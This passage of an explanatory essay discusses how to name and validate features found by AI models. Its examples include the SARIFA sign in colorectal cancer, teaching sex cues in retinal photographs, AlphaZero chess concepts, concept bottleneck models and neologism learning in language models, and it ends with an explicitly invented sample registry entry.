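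Researchers found the pattern through the cluster, but the pathologists' definition is more precise. A different image model or number of clusters would change the cluster's boundary, and nobody can check that boundary through a microscope. The name "tumor-adipose feature" is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify how close the tumor has to be to the fat. Martin and colleagues' rule specifies what must touch, how many cells are needed and how many places are enough, so two people who disagree can look at the same spot and discuss it. The rule still has borderline cases. When Reitsam and colleagues disagreed during their comparison, it was usually about whether a thin rim of stroma lay between the tumor and the fat.

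Two groups found the pattern of tumor cells beside fat in the same year, one starting from a survival model and the other from slides under the microscope. They studied different patients, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern matters. The history is a poor example of a model finding something that people would have missed, since people found it too.

### What a null result in 138 patients can show

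If the tumor-adipose feature predicts outcomes because of direct contact between tumor cells and fat, it should predict little in tumors without that contact. Reitsam and colleagues tested this on 138 SARIFA-negative colorectal cancers from TCGA. Pathologists, not the model, looked for tumor cells close to fat and found them in 45. Survival was not significantly worse in these 45 patients than in the other 93 by any of three measures. Overall survival was somewhat shorter among the 45, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

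The study was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Its power depends on the number of deaths. If 30 of the 138 patients died, it had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.55, the figure from Monza. If 60 died, the chance was a little over one in three. L'Imperio and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 250 patients to be reasonably sure of detecting a hazard ratio of 2.5, a much larger effect.

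The scoring also made an effect harder to find, because Reitsam and colleagues recorded only whether the feature was present, and in Monza the feature was associated with shorter survival only when it was widespread. They also had only one slide for most patients, so they may have recorded some tumors with the feature as lacking it.

A better test would compare tumors with direct contact against tumors with fat nearby but no contact, because finding a significant effect for SARIFA and none for proximity doesn't establish that the two effects differ. Reitsam and colleagues compared gene activity this way. Several genes involved in fat metabolism were more active in the tumors with direct contact, but one of them makes adiponectin, a hormone produced by fat cells, so the difference may only reflect more fat in those samples.

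Direct contact between tumor and fat may well be what matters, but the null result is weak evidence for that. It doesn't show that the feature is harmless when a little stroma separates the two.

### Larger studies of direct contact

Later studies have mostly tested SARIFA rather than the model's feature. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025), a Finnish study of 1,876 patients in two cohorts, was the first validation by an outside group. Three pathologists and five researchers independently judged 30 cases, and their average kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.70 between two readers in the same study for tumor budding. Agreement among eight people is better evidence of a usable definition than agreement between two colleagues.

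In *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025) studied only T3 and T4 tumors. They warn against mistaking the empty gaps of retraction clefts for fat cells. Two pathologists reached a kappa of 0.917 on 150 of the cases.

The largest group comes from the Netherlands Cohort Study, which enrolled 120,852 people in 1986 and followed them to see who developed cancer. In *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer* (2025), Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues classified the colorectal cancers of 1,726 participants. They couldn't classify another 510, mostly because the only available slide didn't show where the tumor met the fat.

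| Study | Patients in survival analysis | SARIFA-positive | Adjusted hazard ratio for death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapiainen and colleagues, first cohort | 1,063 | 30% | 1.75 (1.35–2.25) |
| Tapiainen and colleagues, second cohort | 771 | 31% | 2.09 (1.43–3.05) |
| Foersch and colleagues | 1,298 | 41% | 1.73 (1.37–2.19) |
| Netherlands Cohort Study | 1,726 | 29% | 1.59 (1.35–1.87) |

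The results are consistent, and each analysis adjusts for stage or its components along with other known signs. In the Dutch data, adjustment lowered the hazard ratio from 2.76 to 1.59, so much of the raw association came from SARIFA-positive tumors being more advanced in other ways. Established signs can also be stronger predictors than SARIFA. In Foersch and colleagues' analysis, high tumor budding had a hazard ratio of 4.08, compared with 1.73 for SARIFA.

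Tumor depth could still explain part of SARIFA's remaining predictive value. SARIFA still predicts outcome among T3 tumors alone, but a T3 tumor may have grown just past the muscle or far into the fat. Tapiainen and colleagues measured this distance and found that SARIFA-positive tumors had grown deeper. None of the hazard ratios in the table is adjusted for it. Adding it to the Finnish analysis would be an easy and useful test.

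Two reviews have pooled the evidence. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven cohorts with 5,932 patients and found an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from colorectal cancer. Two of the reviewers come from the Augsburg department that introduced the sign, and the review had too few studies to test whether negative results had gone unpublished. *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (Lao, Tian and Guan, 2026), whose reviewers had no connection to that department, pooled ten studies of several cancers. It found a hazard ratio of 1.52 for death from any cause and rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate.

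Pathologists may find the sign harder to apply in other organs. *SARIFA Is Associated with Lymph Node Metastases*, a study of stomach cancers from Split, Croatia, reports a kappa of 0.70 between two pathologists.

### Whether either sign has reached practice

Neither sign appears to have entered practice guidelines. Foersch and colleagues write that the fifth edition of the WHO classification recommends reporting tumor budding, grade and subtype for the architecture of colorectal cancer, and they argue for adding SARIFA. In their 2026 review, Reitsam and colleagues call for prospective validation first, because all the studies they include are retrospective. They also want to rename SARIFA "tumour–adipocyte contact", which describes what a pathologist sees without claiming that the stroma has failed to react.

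A pathologist could add SARIFA to a report in under a minute, but a doctor would then need to know how to act on it. In the Dutch cohort, patients with stage III or IV cancer who had further treatment after surgery, mostly chemotherapy, were less likely to die of the cancer. The hazard ratio was 0.59 (0.44–0.79) for SARIFA-positive patients and 0.81 (0.59–1.09) for SARIFA-negative ones. Lao and colleagues suggest from this that SARIFA could predict who benefits from treatment. But the difference between the two hazard ratios could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), and doctors had chosen who got treatment, so the treated patients may already have been healthier.

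The answer matters most in stage II, where only some patients benefit from chemotherapy and doctors struggle to identify them. The Dutch study had too few suitable stage II patients to find any significant association. A trial that has already randomized such patients to chemotherapy or observation could provide better evidence if it kept its slides, because pathologists could score them now without knowing who survived.

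## Naming, describing or leaving a feature unnamed

Pathologists could describe the tumor-adipose feature, but other features may be harder to describe. A research team that finds such a feature can describe it as well as existing words allow, keep it as a measurement with a gallery of examples, or coin a word for it. The team can also avoid the problem by building models that use only concepts that already have names.

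### Describing the feature in existing words

Anyone can read a description in existing words, search the literature for it and apply it without the model. But the description may leave out part of the feature. Researchers can estimate how much is lost by teaching people the description and comparing their performance with the model's.

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, suit this kind of test because eye doctors don't learn to tell a patient's sex from them. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that does this well, with an AUROC of 0.93. When it was built, clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

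In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find such differences and teach them. They trained a network to predict sex, then studied heat maps of the areas it relied on and images altered so that the network would rate them as more male or more female. From these they wrote 14 hypotheses, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in men" (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye). Nine of the hypotheses held in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held again in another 400. Men's retinas had a longer network of blood vessels, with more branches and more branching points, vessels covered more of the upper quadrant on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

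Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs and picked the man's eye in each. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and repeated the test.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

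The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage on a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time, much as pathologists' experience gave them none in learning the tumor-adipose feature. Delavari and colleagues mention an older study of sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, a skill that had seemed to take years of practice. Novices did as well as professionals once researchers explained one simple distinguishing feature to them. Finding such a feature may therefore be harder than teaching it, which may take only a sentence.

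Picking the man's eye in 66% of pairs is comparable to an AUROC of 0.66. The network behind the hypotheses scored 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, so people learned to tell the eyes apart nearly as well as that network. But networks with far more training data have reached 0.93 and 0.97, so the five descriptions miss most of the information about sex in the photographs. Other existing terms can capture some of it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of known measurements, such as vessel angles and optic disc shape, reached 0.78 in young adults.

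It is also unclear how much people learned from the descriptions. In the 400 verification photographs, the largest of the five differences was only about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to identify the man's eye in about 58% of pairs. The participants did better than that, perhaps because they combined several cues, had easier photographs, or learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had put into words. A comparison group that practiced with feedback but never heard the descriptions would help separate these explanations.

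### Keeping a measurement and a gallery

A team can also leave the feature undescribed and keep its number in the SAE, its strength in each image, and a gallery of examples. The team then avoids forcing the pattern into the nearest available term and can still test the feature against outcomes.

However, nobody can search the literature for feature 7,316, and pathologists can't easily discuss it without the pictures in front of them. The measurement also depends on one version of one model and can shift with the scanner. Readers also can't tell from a gallery which part of each picture matters.

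Chess provides some evidence that experts can learn from examples alone. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

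They defined a concept as a list of numbers, v, that separates the line of play AlphaZero prefers from a worse line it considered. At each step t along the two lines, v has to satisfy this condition:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are AlphaZero's internal representations of the position in the preferred line and in the worse one. Many lists would satisfy the condition, so the program picks one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which leaves most entries at zero. The inequality as written finds concepts that make a plan attractive, and it is reversed to find concepts that a good plan avoids.

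Most of these candidates were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept each remaining v only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

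Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters never saw a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

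"Correct" means that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but it must be at least about 0.3 because performance fell on two concepts and didn't change on three. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

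The grandmasters may also have learned something more general. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such experienced players are less prone to it. They ran a control with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on positions unrelated to the concept, but they ran no such control with the grandmasters.

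The team found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. They described one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In a puzzle for another concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opposing king, retreats, and some moves later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players know each of these ideas, but the combination is new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

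A gallery of example tissue patches may teach a feature to some pathologists and not to others, which is one reason to add whatever description is possible. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports such a split among people without medical training. Some learned to sense that a breast X-ray was abnormal just from being told whether they were right, and others did not.

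### Allowing a model only named concepts

Some researchers would rather build models that have no unnamed features to explain. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

A concept bottleneck model has two networks. The first estimates a list of named concepts from an image, and the second predicts the answer from that list alone. In one test, the concepts were findings on knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. The model predicted severity about as well as an ordinary network. A doctor who disagrees with one of the findings can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

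This makes each prediction easy to question, but it discards any pattern that isn't on the list. The loss depends on how complete the list is. Doctors already grade knee arthritis by those findings, so little was missing. But the named features in Zafeiriou and colleagues' prostate model provided only part of the evidence for Gleason pattern 4, so a model restricted to them would have lost the rest.

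The restriction can also fail without anyone noticing. The first stage usually passes on probabilities, and their exact values can carry extra information. For example, a model might learn to output 0.71 for bone spurs in one kind of patient and 0.74 in another. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2021. Rounding each concept to "yes" or "no" reduces leakage but also discards information about how uncertain borderline findings are.

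A residual channel is a compromise. It gives the model a second route from the image to the answer:

score = f(ĉ) + r(x)

The residual r(x) covers what the named concepts don't explain. If both parts train together, the residual may explain what the concepts could have explained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou therefore proposed in 2022 to fit the concept part first, freeze it, and train the residual only on what is left. SCOPE's ρ has a similar purpose, but SCOPE calculates it after training the classifier.

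The residual restores accuracy, but it can pick up a stain or a fold as easily as a new sign of disease. It is most useful for flagging cases for closer study. Suppose the concepts contribute 2.1 to one tumor's score and the residual contributes 0.1, while for another tumor the concepts contribute 0.4 and the residual 1.8. The second tumor is a good place to look for an unnamed feature. Researchers should examine such cases individually, because a residual that is small on average can still determine the result for a rare group of patients.

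A concept bottleneck is therefore a reasonable choice for a model that will advise doctors, who need to be able to check its reasoning, but it doesn't help a team find out what an unnamed feature is.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the case for coining words. Their argument is about language models, but it applies to any model with concepts that people lack. It has four premises:

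1. People and machines divide the world differently, so some machine concepts match no human word.
2. To understand or control a machine, people need a way to refer to its concepts and to tell it about theirs.
3. A short word does this better than a long description, because people can reuse it and combine it with other words.
4. Words that last have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be needed, and a word like "thing" conveys too little.

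They conclude that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

The first premise has some support from chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. This shows that the deeper layers represent human concepts less clearly, but they may not contain other concepts clear enough to deserve names. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice is better evidence of a coherent idea that people had missed, though they could still describe it as a combination of familiar ideas.

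Hewitt and colleagues discuss the main objection to coining new words, which is that people can describe something new by combining existing ones. They reply that it may well be possible to describe any concept, but that a long description gets in the way. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant each time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This reply weakens the claim in the paper's title. If a long description is always possible, new words make understanding more convenient but aren't strictly necessary. In pathology, the two approaches work together. SARIFA, for example, is a coined name defined in ordinary terms. If nobody can describe a feature, its name can be defined only by a gallery of examples.

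Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer a way to judge when a new concept is worth having. One of their conditions is that it saves more description than it costs:

L(π) + Σ L_new(f) < Σ L_old(f)

L(π) is the length of the new concept's definition. L_old(f) and L_new(f) are the lengths of the shortest solutions that can be found for a task f without and with the concept, and the sums cover all the tasks. Counting words gives a rough illustration. The pathologists' description of the tumor-adipose feature has 19 words and the name has two. Defining the name and using it once takes 19 + 2 = 21 words, two more than the description alone. Defining it and using it twice takes 23 words, while writing the description twice takes 38.

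Almost any name that people use more than once would pass that test, so Cao and Yang also require that the concept make a new task possible. For a tissue pattern, that task might be finding 200 cases in hospital archives, which no one can do by searching for an SAE feature number. They also point out that people may see a new concept's value only after they have used it, which is another reason to give features provisional names.

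The second major objection is that a name can create an illusion of understanding. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates the fact in grander words. Biologists also named mesosomes long before they knew that these were artifacts.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, but they think new words make false understanding less likely. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar word suggests that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar word would remind researchers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't found yet.

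Both effects are plausible, and an experiment could show which is larger. Researchers could give three groups of pathologists the same gallery, labeling the feature with a familiar term for one group, a coined word for another and a number for the third. Each pathologist would rate how well they understood the feature and then try to identify it in new patches. If the coined word raised confidence but not accuracy, the objection would be right. If the familiar term raised confidence even more, also without improving accuracy, Hewitt and colleagues would have a good reason to prefer new words to borrowed ones.

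They also argue that a new word works only for a concept the learner could grasp with guidance. A word for a pattern that people can't see would let pathologists talk about a measurement, but they would still need the model to find the pattern.

### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues turned the proposal into a method and tested it in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025). A language model represents each word or piece of a word as an embedding. The method adds an embedding for one new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

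The team used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They started the new word's embedding as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word such as "accurate". Then they took 700 questions and added a request to each, asking for an answer of the kind the new word stood for. Each question came with a desired answer, such as a single sentence, and an answer typical of the model's normal behavior. Training adjusted only the new embedding to make this quantity small:

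loss = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)) − log σ(βΔ₊)

Δ₊ measures how much more likely the desired answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale, and Δ₋ measures the same for the normal answer. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The term with both Δs rewards the model for favoring the desired answer over the normal one. The other term rewards it for making the desired answer itself more likely. Without that term, the model could do well just by making the normal answer very unlikely.

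The model next describes what the word means, which the team calls self-verbalization. The team asked it for synonyms and gave it a 12-question questionnaire. A larger model condensed the questionnaire answers into one long description. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training examples contained no description of the word.

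The model could have made such a description up, so the last step is to test it. In plug-in evaluation, researchers replace the new word in the request with the description and see whether the model behaves the same way. The score is the share of the gap between normal behavior and the training examples that the request closes:

gap closed = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

| What the word stood for | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
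|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked almost as well as the word, but a description that sounds right can fail. Gemma produced "detailed" as a synonym for the word that led to long answers, yet asking it for detailed answers made them slightly shorter.

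A high score doesn't guarantee a faithful description either. The long description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. These made the model's answers more wrong than the training examples, which raised the score above 100%, but producing gibberish isn't the same concept as answering incorrectly. The score measures only one property of the answers, so quite different instructions can score well.

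Some synonyms worked even though they seemed odd to Hewitt and colleagues, who call them machine-only synonyms. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer shrank from 37 sentences to 4.

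The word "lack" may be less alien than that name suggests. Someone who heard the phrase "a lack answer" might well guess that the answer would be missing something. An experiment could test whether people find a synonym unrelated, but here the researchers relied on their own impressions. The word "tiny" is a clearer case of an unrelated synonym. It made answers somewhat more wrong, closing 24% of the gap.

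These experiments mostly used concepts that already have ordinary names, which made the results easy to check. In the one closest to an unnamed feature, the team trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no everyday description. Requests with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model was given a few examples instead. For short answers, which are easy to recognize, the examples worked better (92% against 74%). A new word may therefore help most when a property is hard to describe.

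In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B. They trained one new word to request answers under 50 words and another to request answers suited to schoolchildren. They compared these words with plain instructions and with fine-tuning, which adjusted about 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a new word.

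| Gap closed | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Plain instructions | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which explains the negative average. Measured by the median answer, it closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues say they didn't look for the best fine-tuning setup, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

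Plain English instructions worked as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for children's answers. A new word may add little when existing words describe a concept well.

The last row counts against the premise that new words combine easily, because the effect of the children's word mostly disappeared when a request included both words. Hewitt and colleagues had better results with combinations, especially after training the words in more varied sentences, so the problem may be the training rather than the idea. Mistral also made up words when asked about the children's word, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

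Pathologists could adapt the method to a vision-language model. Researchers would train a new word on patches with and without an unnamed feature, ask the model to describe the word, and use the description to pick out new patches. Those choices should match how strongly the feature is measured in each patch. Pathologists would also need to pick patches from the same description, because "lack" shows that a description can work for one model, and even for a second, without helping a person.

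### What a provisional entry should record

A team can start by combining these options. It can keep the measurement and the gallery, add the best available description, and give the feature a working name so that others can collect cases. Pathology's provisional entities served a similar purpose. People may treat the working name as a diagnosis, so it should come with a record of what the team does and doesn't know.

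The record should include these things:

- **Identity:** a permanent number, a neutral working name, a description, and the exact model and feature the pattern came from. The number stays the same if the name changes, so researchers can still find old cases.
- **Examples and near misses:** typical and weak examples from many patients and hospitals, and similar-looking patches that lack the feature. Near misses show where the pattern ends, which typical examples can't do.
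- **Agreement:** how consistently people who had no part in finding the feature can identify it in new images, and how well the same people do on an established term.
- **Tests:** what the feature has passed, what it has failed, and what nobody has tried.
- **Known confounders:** anything else that changes with the feature, such as the scanner, the hospital or the tumor's grade.
- **Conditions for change:** the results that would lead the team to rename the feature, drop a claim about it or withdraw it.

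The entry below is an example. The feature, the name and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Permanent number | 0001 |
| Working name | Beaded strands |
| Description | In breast cancer, thin pink strands between groups of tumor cells, with small dark nuclei at nearly even intervals. Cell type unknown. |
| Source | Feature 7,316 of an SAE with 12,288 features, with the versions of the SAE and foundation model |
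| Measurement | Share of tumor patches in which the feature's strength is above 1.5 |
| Examples | 60 patches from 60 patients at six hospitals, a third of them weak |
| Near misses | 40 patches showing tumor cells in single file, small blood vessels cut lengthwise, or rows of lymphocytes |
| Agreement | Four outside pathologists, 200 new patches, a quarter with the pattern: kappa 0.56. Same readers on single-file tumor cells, equally common: 0.63 |
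| Tests passed | Close match in four of five other SAEs. AUROC for relapse 0.64 across all hospitals and 0.61 within hospitals |
| Tests not passed | Hazard ratio for relapse 1.25 (0.88–1.78) after adjustment for grade, tumor size and lymph nodes |
| Tests not done | Outside cohort, antibody stains, frozen tissue |
| Known confounders | Stronger in thick slices and on one of two scanners. More common in high-grade tumors |
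| Permitted use | Research and collecting cases, not patients' reports |
| Rename if | Antibody stains identify the cells as one known type in at least 80% of examples |
| Drop the claim about relapse if | An outside cohort with at least 300 relapses finds no association after the same adjustment |
| Withdraw if | Thinner slices of the same tumors don't show the pattern, or a second group of trained readers has a kappa below 0.40 |
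| Next review | In two years |

The antibody stains should come first. They are fairly cheap, and they could end the search for a name because all three near misses are structures pathologists already know. If the nuclei belong to small blood vessels, the feature needs only an ordinary description, such as "evenly spaced nuclei along small vessels". The cases collected under the working name would still be useful, because the feature's permanent number links them to the new name.

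The relapse result shows why dropping a claim should be separate from withdrawing the entry. The adjusted hazard ratio is compatible with both no effect and a 78% higher rate of relapse. Even if a larger study found no effect, pathologists might still be able to recognize the strands, and the strands might matter for something else, such as response to a drug. If the strands disappeared in thinner slices, that would suggest they were an artifact, and other claims about them would be doubtful too.

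The team should set the thresholds before it sees the new results. Otherwise its members could blame a kappa of 0.35 on the readers, or look for a group of patients in which the association still holds. The values are partly a matter of judgment. A kappa of 0.40 is a low threshold, but pathologists do no better on some established categories.

A withdrawn entry should stay public, along with the reason it was withdrawn. Another team may train a different SAE on slides from the same hospitals, find the same evenly spaced nuclei, and need to know that they appear only in thick slices.
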